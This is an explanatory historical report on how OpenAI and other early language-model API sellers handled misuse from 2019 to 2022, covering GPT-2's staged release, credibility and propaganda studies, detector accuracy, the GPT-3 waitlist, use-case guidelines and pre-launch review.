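# Acceptable-use policies and use-case review in early commercial language-model APIs, 2019 to 2022

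## Language models sold as a service, and the misuse developers feared

A large language model is a program that generates text. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, began selling access to one, GPT-3, in 2020. AI21 Labs in Israel and Cohere in Canada followed in 2021. All three companies kept their models on their own servers and sold access through an API (application programming interface). Customers, mostly software developers building their own products, sent text to the model and got text back.

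The sellers had to decide who could use their models and for what. They wrote acceptable-use policies, the contractual rules on what customers may do with a service. OpenAI also ran a use-case review, a check of each customer's application before launch. Software that labelled text as acceptable or not, and staff who looked for violations, caught some of the misuse that the rules and the review did not prevent. Most of these measures took shape before ChatGPT gave the public direct access to a language model at the end of 2022.

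### A model that continues text

The version of GPT-3 that OpenAI first sold was a base model, trained only to continue text and not to follow or refuse instructions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the method for GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. The company trained a network of 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages.

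Suppose a customer sends a model the text, or prompt, "Whisk two eggs with the sugar, then". Software splits the prompt into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, so this prompt is about nine tokens long. The model then estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, giving "add" a high probability and "parliament" a low one. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until it has a sentence or a page. No step checks whether the text is correct, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

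If the prompt is the first two lines of a racist tirade, the model works the same way, and the most likely continuation is more of the tirade. Training rewarded the model for matching whatever text came next, and the web has plenty of abuse as well as plenty of recipes. OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style and content of its prompt. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI staff acknowledged that they had at first seen GPT-3 as an internal research artifact and had filtered toxic material from its training text less aggressively than they might have.

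A base model is also hard to sell safely because it has no particular purpose, so the seller can't easily predict what buyers will do with it. OpenAI (2020) advertised the API as a "text in, text out" interface for virtually any English-language task, which a customer could "program" by putting a few examples in the prompt. Buyers' uses were easier to predict for the narrower AI services that companies already sold, such as software that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative.

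### Publishing the weights or selling access

A developer can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can then run it on their own or rented machines. The developer sees none of the prompts and cannot take the copy back. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) found that several developers have done so. But the developer would have to learn of a breach from someone else, and could not respond by closing the user's account.

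With an API, every prompt and completion passes through the developer's servers. The developer can inspect them, cap the number of requests, change the terms for all customers at once, or quickly cut off a single customer. OpenAI gave this control over misuse as one of three reasons for selling GPT-3 through an API, a year after it released GPT-2's weights in stages.

That control lets the developer enforce an API's use policy. The developer still has to work out which uses are harmful, and a prompt for marketing copy can look much the same whether the product is vitamins or a fake cure.

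### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that comes from what a person chooses to do with a model. For example, OpenAI reported that people had used its API to write spam promoting dubious medical products. Training the model to follow instructions better would only have improved the spam, because the model was already writing what the spammers wanted.

Misalignment means a model pursuing or producing something other than what its developers or users intend. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives a harmless example from Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI. Leike said that if a user asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might explain the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The model would be guessing how the text would continue if it came from a random web page, rather than giving the explanation the user wanted.

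Fixing the Moon answer requires changing the model and testing the result. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts and ranked the model's answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on both and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should use only information from a supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%.

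The same experiments show why training a model to follow instructions could not prevent misuse. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of equal size when prompted to be as biased as possible. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that a model that follows intentions better is easier to misuse. Developers therefore also needed controls on the people giving the instructions, and the available ones were rules, customer vetting and account policing. When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, it kept application review, content filters and monitoring in place, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

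The two problems do overlap. Developers can address misuse through training, by teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, though in early 2022 OpenAI still called reliable refusal an open research problem. A filter that blocks a slur works the same way whether the user asked for the slur or the model produced it unprompted. Even so, the distinction became a way to divide staff. OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety teams" that define usage policies, monitor use and take enforcement action, then pass what they learn to "upstream" safety teams. It is less clear that the work was split so neatly in 2020, when the company had only just acquired customers.

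### A contract form from internet providers

Acceptable-use policies are decades older than language-model APIs. The US National Science Foundation, which funded the main American internet backbone until 1995, used one to reserve the network for research and education. The policy's 1992 version allowed announcements of new products for researchers "but not advertising of any kind".

Commercial providers kept the form of the use policy but changed its contents. Killalea (2000), in *Recommended Internet Service Provider Security Services and Procedures*, set out what the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, expected of providers, including web hosts and e-mail services. A use policy should govern every contract for an internet connection and state as explicitly as possible what customers may and may not do and which sanctions follow violations.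 Providers should also post the policy publicly, so that outsiders know what the provider considers appropriate and how it will respond to violations. Killalea's example of a prohibited activity was IP spoofing, which means forging a sender's network address.

Klyman finds acceptable-use policies at websites, social media companies, cloud services, schools and public libraries. The closest parallel to a language model may be a library's 3D printer, which also makes things on request. Some libraries forbid patrons to print gun parts or swastikas. Policies for older services mostly restrict what users put in, such as posts or files, while those for language models restrict what users get the system to produce. Because the developer's own system writes the forbidden text, the developer has a stake in it that an internet provider carrying other people's email does not quite have.

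The policy becomes binding when the developer writes it into its terms of service or a model licence. Developers typically respond to violations by limiting the user's requests or banning the account. Klyman mainly criticizes the lack of accountability, because developers alone decide what counts as acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce it.

### Customers and their users

A company might use GPT-3 to build and sell a tool for writing advertisements. When a shop owner types in a product description, the company's software inserts it into a longer prompt, sends that to OpenAI and displays the completion. In this example, OpenAI is the developer, the company is its customer and the shop owner is the end user.

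OpenAI's contract is with the company that offers the tool. The shop owner has agreed to the tool's terms and may not know which model is behind it, but OpenAI's rules still limit what the tool can produce. OpenAI can apply those rules to the shop owner only through the company, so it has to make the company responsible for its users. From the start, OpenAI asked applicants who their end users were and how they planned to address misuse, and it said it would end access for applications with too few guardrails against misuse by end users. A company could therefore lose access even if it had no bad intentions itself.

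The developer sees the text and the customer's account, but usually only the customer knows anything about the person typing. OpenAI noted that "user" could mean either the company building an application or the person using it, depending on context. This ambiguity matters for a model trained to follow "the user's" intentions. Cloud companies also resell models under their own contracts, and Klyman could not establish how far developers' policies carry over into those contracts.

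### What developers feared by 2018

Fears of misuse predated commercial language-model APIs. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) collected them in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, after a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, civil-liberties and security organisations, and OpenAI. They distinguished their work from AI safety research, which they described as concerned with unintended harm, and considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years.

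Much of their case rests on the cost of labour. An ordinary phishing e-mail goes to many people and pays off even if very few fall for it. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to one victim, works better but takes a skilled person to research the victim and write convincingly. If software does the research and writing, attackers can send tailored messages to many people. More attackers can afford to do this, and they can do it more often. They can also target people who were not previously worth the effort, including those whose language they don't speak.

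Brundage and colleagues made a similar argument about politics. Software already wrote routine financial and sports reports, and they argued that it could also write fake news, run accounts that pass for people with political views, and send each message to those most likely to believe it. They had weaker evidence for this argument. They pointed to demonstrations in which automatically generated text had fooled people, but said it was unclear how much political bots had shaped public opinion.

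The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence (2018) listed central access licensing as a possible response. Users would reach a capability through remote data centres without receiving the code, under terms that forbade malicious use. Speed limits would make mass attacks harder, and the terms would give the provider a basis for legal action. The GPT-3 API, released two years later, closely resembled this arrangement. The report also warned that well-meaning researchers would be less able to see the underlying technology, that attackers might reconstruct a model from its answers, and that power would become concentrated in a few companies. It left open how well a provider could tell malicious uses from others, and whether outsiders would soon build equivalents.

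OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, is mostly about much more powerful future systems, but OpenAI also wrote in it that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The company quoted that line in February 2019 when it held back the full GPT-2. The malicious uses it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing, all of which had appeared in the 2018 report. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote both that report and the GPT-2 announcement.

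### Timeline

- **14 February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases only a much smaller version.
- **May 2019:** OpenAI releases a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2.
- **November 2019:** OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 weights.
- **11 June 2020:** OpenAI opens its API in private beta, with models from the GPT-3 family.
- **August 2021:** AI21 Labs opens access to its Jurassic-1 models.
- **November 2021:** OpenAI ends the waitlist for its API.
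- **27 January 2022:** OpenAI announces that InstructGPT models are now the API's default.
- **June 2022:** Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs publish joint best practices for deploying language models.
- **9 November 2022:** OpenAI stops requiring customers to register their applications.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

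## GPT-2 in 2019: releasing a model in stages

OpenAI first tried to limit misuse of a language model by releasing GPT-2 in stages. Between February and November 2019, it published four versions, from smallest to largest, with a few months between them to study the effects. It had no customers to vet or API traffic to monitor, so it could control only the timing of the releases.

### Four models in nine months

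On 14 February OpenAI described a model of 1.5 billion parameters and released the weights of a version less than a tenth that size, with a paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the three larger models, the training code and the training dataset, which it had built from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no schedule for further releases and promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again after six months.

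The phrase "staged release" came in May, when OpenAI published the next size up. It defined the term as the gradual release of a family of models, so that people could examine each one, debate its consequences and see what its release had changed. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's main report on the exercise, gave the full sequence:

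| 2019 | Weights released | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | Paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355M | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774M | First version of the report, template for a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5B | Updated report, a stronger detector |

Some documents call the two smallest models 117M and 345M instead of 124M and 355M. OpenAI had miscounted the parameters, according to a note in its *gpt-2* code repository.

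Four research groups got access to the larger models before the public did. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the output, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use the models. The University of Oregon tested the models for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could recognise text the models had generated. Partners received a model under a legal agreement, generated text with it through a secure interface, or did both.

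Under the agreement, a partner could use the model only for research purposes listed in its own contract, and could not sell it or pass it on. It had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was small. Approving uses one organisation at a time was slow even with four partners, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting an organisation once and then giving it several models on the same terms. OpenAI soon faced the same problem with many more applicants when it began reviewing uses of GPT-3.

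OpenAI also chose the people who would assess GPT-2, and could withdraw their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, warned that outside auditors might hold back unflattering results for fear of losing early access. It proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets that access.

### How OpenAI decided

In May OpenAI listed what it had considered before releasing the 355M model:

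- how easily different kinds of users could get coherent text from each size of model, and how much human work that took
- how likely others were to replicate and publish the larger models, and how soon
- evidence of use in the wild, and experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe
- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as OpenAI's own generator of product reviews
- demand for the models for beneficial purposes
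- the views of experts and of people the release might affect

OpenAI did not assign weights to these factors and said it was unsure about some of them. It judged the 355M model's risk of misuse to be higher than the smallest model's but well below the full model's. It also thought many others could already train a similar model.

By August, OpenAI's case for further release relied more on replication. It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size model. In November, OpenAI said that the 1.5B model's output was only slightly more credible than the 774M model's and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues also listed good uses that people had found for the smaller models, including grammar correction, code completion and games.

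Some of these factors favour release no matter how dangerous the model is. If competitors will soon publish an equivalent, withholding the model achieves little, even if the equivalent will do harm. Solaiman and colleagues accepted this, writing that secrecy could not stop motivated people from reproducing the larger versions once OpenAI had described the method and released smaller ones. The delay could still give researchers time to build detectors and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read.

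### Did readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran the credibility surveys. In an early round, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In its post releasing the 774M model, OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

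Kreps and McCain then ran a test without a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. About 200 people per model, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the three ratings and rescaled the sum to an index from 1 to 10.

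The 355M model averaged 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, although the 1.5B model's best stories did better, with 19 readers giving top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774M model. Many readers complained that they couldn't follow the story's logic. One objected that the story had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars. Several suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that the writer was not human.

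These figures are limited evidence that readers find GPT-2 convincing. Kreps and McCain reported no score for a genuine article in this round, so the 6.91 cannot be compared with one. They tested the models one after another, on a single foreign-policy topic, and measured whether people found a story credible rather than whether it changed anyone's mind.

The survey results also came too late for the decision they were most relevant to, because the 774M model was already public when they appeared in October. The index rose by 0.65 points between the 355M and 774M models and by another 0.19 between the 774M and 1.5B models. The last step then looked harmless, although the total rise from 355M to 1.5B was 0.84 points. Judging each release only against the previous one makes it easy to approve a series of small steps without considering the total increase.

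### Propaganda on four ideologies

The Middlebury researchers Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie studied what happens when someone adapts the model. They fine-tuned four versions of GPT-2, training each one further on a small collection of texts. They trained one on the manifestos of white-supremacist mass shooters and another on translated speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. They trained a Marxist-Leninist version on works by Lenin and Mao, and an anarchist version on 22 issues of the magazine Green Anarchy.

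The researchers prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", used the last sentence of the answer as the next prompt, and repeated this three times. They collected about 50 such texts per version. They had no good way to score ideology, so they looked at which words were distinctive of each version and whether software could sort the outputs by topic. The four sets separated fairly cleanly, and each used the vocabulary of its sources. Some outputs did not fit the intended ideology. The white-supremacist version, for example, once produced a call for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because a manifesto had quoted that view to rebut it.

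Newhouse and colleagues showed that a small team could produce on-message propaganda in quantity. They did not test whether it would recruit anyone, and they had not yet run a planned survey of experts and ordinary readers. But their method matters more for release policy than the quality of the output, because anyone with the published weights could do the same without being observed.

### A detector that was right 95% of the time

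Because people might not be able to tell machine text from human text, OpenAI trained a classifier to do it. The classifier was based on RoBERTa, a Facebook language model that analyses text but does not generate it. It correctly labelled the full GPT-2's output and ordinary web pages about 95% of the time. OpenAI published the detector but said it was not accurate enough to use alone.

Most sites have far more human text than machine text, so even a fairly accurate detector can flag mostly human posts. Suppose a website has a million posts, 10,000 of them from GPT-2, and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It flags 9,500 machine posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts are human. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, the detector would wrongly flag only 990 human posts on the same site.

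The 95% accuracy was also measured under favourable conditions. The test passages were 510 tokens long, and accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. Accuracy could fall to chance when the text was generated with a different method of picking words from the one used in the detector's training data, though training on a mixture of methods helped a good deal. Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy, to 76% for an earlier, simpler detector tested on a GPT-2 model adapted to write Amazon reviews. Publishing the detector also let spammers check their text against it before posting.

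Solaiman and colleagues therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement and with data about the accounts, such as how fast they post and how many share an internet address. The Middlebury team found that Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, missed most of their fine-tuned propaganda but almost never flagged human writing. From this they concluded that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred could justify a closer look at an account or network, though not the removal of a particular post.

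### What "no strong evidence of misuse" could show

OpenAI looked for misuse mainly by following websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation or organised hate. Its staff also talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. OpenAI sorted possible attackers into three groups: people with little skill who were driven by curiosity or ideology, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers.

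They found talk about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code and no sign of anyone carrying it out. OpenAI attributed the talk, which had declined by mid-May, to the press coverage in February. The people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. In November OpenAI summed this up as "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

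Amateurs trying to build a GPT-2 spam kit would probably have asked for help on a forum, so the lack of such requests is decent evidence that few were trying. It is almost no evidence about intelligence services, which do not plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limit and noted that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Competent spammers would have been hard to detect. They had good reason to keep quiet, and their work would have appeared as short reviews and comments, which detectors handled worst. Solaiman and colleagues cited an experiment in which researchers had already fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write convincing fake reviews for Yelp and Amazon. OpenAI could not check whether anyone was doing this for money.

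There was also little time to look for misuse, because the 774M model had been public for less than three months when OpenAI released the full 1.5B model. Evidence of misuse could only have changed the next release. OpenAI said in August that malicious use of the 774M model might alter its plans for the 1.5B model.

OpenAI did find spam on the GPT-3 API, where it could read the traffic. This suggests that monitoring forums is a poor substitute for reading logs, though it doesn't prove that people had been spamming with GPT-2 unnoticed, because GPT-3 produced much better text. Solaiman and colleagues expected misuse to become more likely once someone offered an easy public interface for generating text in bulk, because unskilled people could then misuse the model.

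### Hype, open science and the cost of a copy

Many researchers disliked the decision from the start. Some called it a publicity stunt, and OpenAI had given selected news outlets a demonstration of the model it was withholding, as Nolan (2025) recounted in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. The charge is hard to test because the headlines would have been the same whether OpenAI was sincerely warning the public or marketing the model.

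The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard assessed the safety argument on its own terms in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, estimated what it would cost to train a copy. GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters of its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so a copy might need eighty for a month. Renting them would cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that allowing for mistakes.

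At that price, Howard expected the delay to last at least a couple of months. He thought a warning period was worthwhile, and compared releasing the model without one to publishing a software flaw before anyone could fix it. But $100,000 would stop small organisations that wanted to study the technology or defend against it, without stopping the threat he considered most serious, a foreign government trying to swing an election. He did not reach a conclusion.

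In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued that restricting access makes sense for technologies that destroy things, such as nuclear weapons, but not for those that deceive. Zhang wrote that Photoshop did little lasting damage because everybody knows photographs can be faked, and expected the same of generated text. Zhang also argued that withholding models would stop other scientists from checking results and building on them. Zhang could accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date, which it had not done. The Gradient also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which disputed the assumption that access to AI is always good.

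The Photoshop comparison applies to only part of what OpenAI feared. Public awareness that text can be faked may make a fake news story less effective, but it helps much less against large volumes of generated text, since a forum full of machine-written abuse is unusable even if every reader knows its source.

A replication of GPT-2 soon tested Howard's estimate. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced it in June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimated that the work took about 200 hours and cost €600 to €800, with free computing from a Google research programme. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

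OpenAI staff talked with Leahy for an hour but did not change Leahy's decision to release the model. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that quotes Leahy at length. Leahy still stood by most of the case for release, but concluded that researchers would one day build something truly dangerous and needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. Withholding the model turned out to be a small sacrifice, because it was weaker than the smallest one OpenAI had released. In an *Addendum*, Leahy admitted to beginner's mistakes in measuring it, such as letting training and test data mix.

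Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, replicated GPT-2 with colleagues in August, shortly after OpenAI released the 774M model. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they adapted the code of another text generator and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about $50,000 worth of computing from Google. The model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of their tests, and they published the weights. Neither student had worked on language models before, and part of their argument was that many other people could therefore do the same.

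They also argued that defenders needed large models because a generator is the best detector of its own text. OpenAI's experiments partly contradicted this, since its RoBERTa detector beat detectors of the same size built from GPT-2. Training a RoBERTa detector requires samples of GPT-2's output, but OpenAI had been publishing those since May. The argument is stronger for fine-tuned versions, since researchers need the weights to imitate what an attacker might do.

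OpenAI's delay therefore kept a full-sized GPT-2 from the public for about six months rather than nine. Even that depended on the restraint of at least five other groups, and one group was enough to end it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, treats this dependence on coordination as a central difficulty of staged release. OpenAI couldn't find out how far most replication efforts had got.

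Because OpenAI withheld the dataset, the Brown students built their own version, OpenWebText, which became a standard resource for training language models. It was the most downloaded dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in its peak month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

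Free computing helped both replications, and training costs have since fallen sharply. In a January 2026 note that the blogger Simon Willison reposted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of OpenAI's original training run at about $43,000 and said that training a model of similar ability now costs $73.

The more awkward objection is that staged release may mainly delay the least dangerous attackers. Solaiman and colleagues expected it to affect mostly those with low or middling skill. EleutherAI, a research group that Leahy co-founded, later argued in *Why Release a Large Language Model* that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably do more than 99% of the damage, and that they can build their own models. The 99% figure is a guess, however, and it fits election interference better than spam, where many small operators can together cause a large nuisance.

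### A test of publication norms

OpenAI told its critics that it was trying out a way of publishing. It called the February decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. By November, other developers had released larger language models, which removed much of the safety argument for waiting. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

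Some developers copied the approach. Grover's makers at first held back its larger versions, and Hugging Face declined to release some of its own models. AI21 Labs, which later competed with OpenAI in selling API access, released only a 345M version of its text generator, HAIM. These were small steps by laboratories that were already in contact with one another. OpenAI had never said what result would count as success.

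Staged release also proved fragile when a company had more to lose. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### The argument over GPT-2 in 2025

Six years later, OpenAI explained the decision differently. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it said it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise on existing systems by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as the example. It now expects gradual progress and prefers "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, watching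 how people use them and improving the safeguards.

Miles Brundage, who had helped make the GPT-2 decision and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Brundage also denied that any part of the decision was based on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

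The documents support Brundage's account of the motive. The February 2019 announcement cites concerns about spam, impersonation and fake news, and never mentions AGI. It did present the decision as a case study for later, harder ones, so the decision was partly a rehearsal, but people can rehearse for gradual change too. Brundage's description of the method fits the period from May onwards, but not February, when OpenAI had released one small model and announced no plan to release the others.

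Brundage's larger worry was that if OpenAI remembered GPT-2 as a false alarm, its staff might need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they could delay anything. The record of 2019 is weak evidence of a false alarm, because OpenAI would have seen much the same thing whether the model was harmless, the delay was useful, or misuse went unnoticed. Jack Clark, who was also behind the decision, has taken a humbler view. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark compared the problem to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

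Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time. GPT-2's staged release came fairly close to this, since each model was two to three times the size of the one before. Trager doubted that OpenAI's later systems would differ so little from their predecessors.

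## GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021: the waitlist and the review of each application

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, it gave three reasons for selling access rather than publishing GPT-3's weights. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. An API would let smaller companies use the models, many of which were so large that only big companies had the money and expertise to run them. OpenAI also wanted to be able to adjust access if an application turned out to be harmful, since it could not predict what people would do with the models.

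The second reason somewhat weakens the third. If few people could run GPT-3, publishing it would not have directly helped many small-time spammers, although a company with enough hardware could have rented it to them without asking what they would use it for. An API made sense for both money and safety, so it is impossible to tell from the choice alone how much each mattered.

### Waiting for access

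OpenAI began with a private beta, whose first users included the search company Algolia, the study-tool maker Quizlet and Reddit. Everyone else had to apply. In July 2020, the MIT Technology Review article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* described the company as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants.

The request form was short. Flowrite's *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days* (2020) reproduces its main question, which asked for a brief description of the intended use and any initial thoughts about benefits and risks. Flowrite, a start-up that wanted to build a tool for writing e-mails, answered in about 200 words. OpenAI already had tens of thousands of applications, and Flowrite could only guess how the company ranked them.

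Flowrite's team had seen tweets suggesting that e-mailing Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, could speed up an application. They wrote to Brockman and several other employees, and also drew "some love" on a flipchart and took a picture of themselves with it. They got access five days after applying and launched their product five weeks later.

Others waited much longer. In *Broken Waitlist with GPT-3 needs Discussing*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Stuart complained of waiting about eight months, until December. (If that was December 2020, the wait was less than seven months, since the API had opened on 11 June.) In *What are you building with GPT-3?* (2021), a discussion among independent developers, one person was still trying to get access after more than a year. A developer who had been given access advised applicants to put up a good website, show that they had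 a real project and avoid sensitive areas such as medical chatbots. This developer thought an application to use GPT-3 "for fun" was certain to fail.

Stuart complained mainly about fairness. Some people had got in through connections, and someone on the freelance marketplace Fiverr was selling access for $395, with reviews from buyers. OpenAI replied on the forum that the sale was unacceptable and violated its terms. It added that such incidents might happen occasionally because tens of thousands of people had access.

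The waitlist did little to control what people did with the model. *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, one developer's guide, recommended applying as early as possible with even a rough idea, because the finished product did not have to match the application. But the waitlist limited how many new users OpenAI had to monitor at once while it was still learning what to look for.

### Experimenting on a quota

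A developer with access could try prompts in the Playground, a web page for sending text to the model, and call the API from their own software. Access was free at first. Tech Monitor (2020) reported that from October 2020 the free allowance was 100,000 tokens or three months, whichever ran out first. After that, $100 a month bought two million tokens, or about 3,000 pages of text, and $400 a month bought ten million.

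A full-length tweet is about 70 tokens, so the free allowance covered roughly 1,400 tweets, not counting the prompts. At the $100 rate, each additional tweet cost about a third of a cent. A price that low would not have stopped a spammer, so the limits on volume mattered more. OpenAI capped each customer's total use with token quotas and the speed of that use with rate limits. It later noted that rate limits meant to curb spam also helped honest customers control their spending.

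The prices were a bigger problem for free products with many users. Murat Ayfer ran Philosopher AI, a website that wrote short texts on any topic a visitor entered. He told Tech Monitor that the site had answered 850,000 queries, which he estimated would have cost about $6,000 at the new prices, or nearly $18,000 including the extra text the site added to each prompt. Synced (2020) reported worries that GPT-3 would be too expensive for start-ups.

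### What the guidelines allowed

Sensible developers read OpenAI's use-case guidelines before building anything. The guidelines defined safety as freedom from conditions that can cause "physical, psychological, or social harm to people", as quoted in *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers (Tingiris, 2021). This definition was so broad that developers relied on the more specific lists of uses that followed it.

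The guidelines sorted uses into three tiers: those OpenAI almost always approved, those it decided case by case, and those it disallowed. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives extracting keywords from a passage as an example of a generally safe use and spam as a disallowed one. The sample application in *Exploring GPT-3* answered questions using only a file of answers the developer had supplied, which put it in the "Almost-always approvable" tier. OpenAI still reviewed the application individually, and being in that tier did not guarantee approval.

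Summarisers were in the middle tier. Under the guidelines, OpenAI generally did not approve summarisers that accepted any text a user submitted. According to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, OpenAI sometimes approved those that accepted no more than a paragraph, or 150 tokens, and used its content filter to exclude unsafe text. Chatbots needed a clear business purpose or some other clear value to the user.

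OpenAI disallowed applications that misled users into thinking a person had written the replies. In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, a member of its staff said that a product did not have to name GPT-3 or OpenAI as long as users knew that the content was not human-written. OpenAI also barred applications that recreated the API or the Playground for people without accounts. Otherwise, any approved customer could have given access to people OpenAI was still vetting.

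The rules changed as OpenAI went along. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) dates several of the changes:

- **26 February 2021:** OpenAI clarified that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators.
- **12 March 2021:** It added detailed requirements for case-by-case uses.
- **4 August 2021:** It added information about generating computer code.
- **15 November 2021:** It revised the lists of almost always approved and disallowed uses, and added rules on content.

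The word "clarified" suggests that some developers had thought tweet generators were allowed. Shevlane, citing OpenAI's 2021 documentation, lists social media posts as a case-by-case use. That listing may reflect an earlier version of the guidelines or refer to other kinds of posts. In the forum thread *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, a developer asked about a tool that would suggest improvements while a user typed a post, as Grammarly does. Someone replied that this would probably be fine because the user had to supply the raw material, and what OpenAI wanted to prevent was endless misinformation. The thread does not show whether the reply came from OpenAI.

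### The pre-launch form

Developers could test an application among up to five people without approval, as users learned on the forum. Anyone serving API outputs to more than five had to file a pre-launch review request, even if the audience was an internal team or beta testers. The rule also covered the API's search function, which generated no text.

One developer in the thread used GPT-3 to identify which musicians a public comment was about. The developer's system looked up the names in its own database, tagged the comment and discarded the model's output. A staff member named Tabarak replied that this still counted as going live, because a live application was using the output, and recommended filing a request. New features of an approved product also needed a review.

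A late version of OpenAI's form asked for the following:

- contact details, including a LinkedIn profile, and the company's website
- a description in no more than five lines, the API features involved and the primary use case
- a video of up to two minutes per feature, showing several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate
- the most text an end user could enter, leaving out anything the application added behind the scenes, and the most tokens the model could return
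- the kinds of end users, such as businesses or academics, and the terms of any free trial
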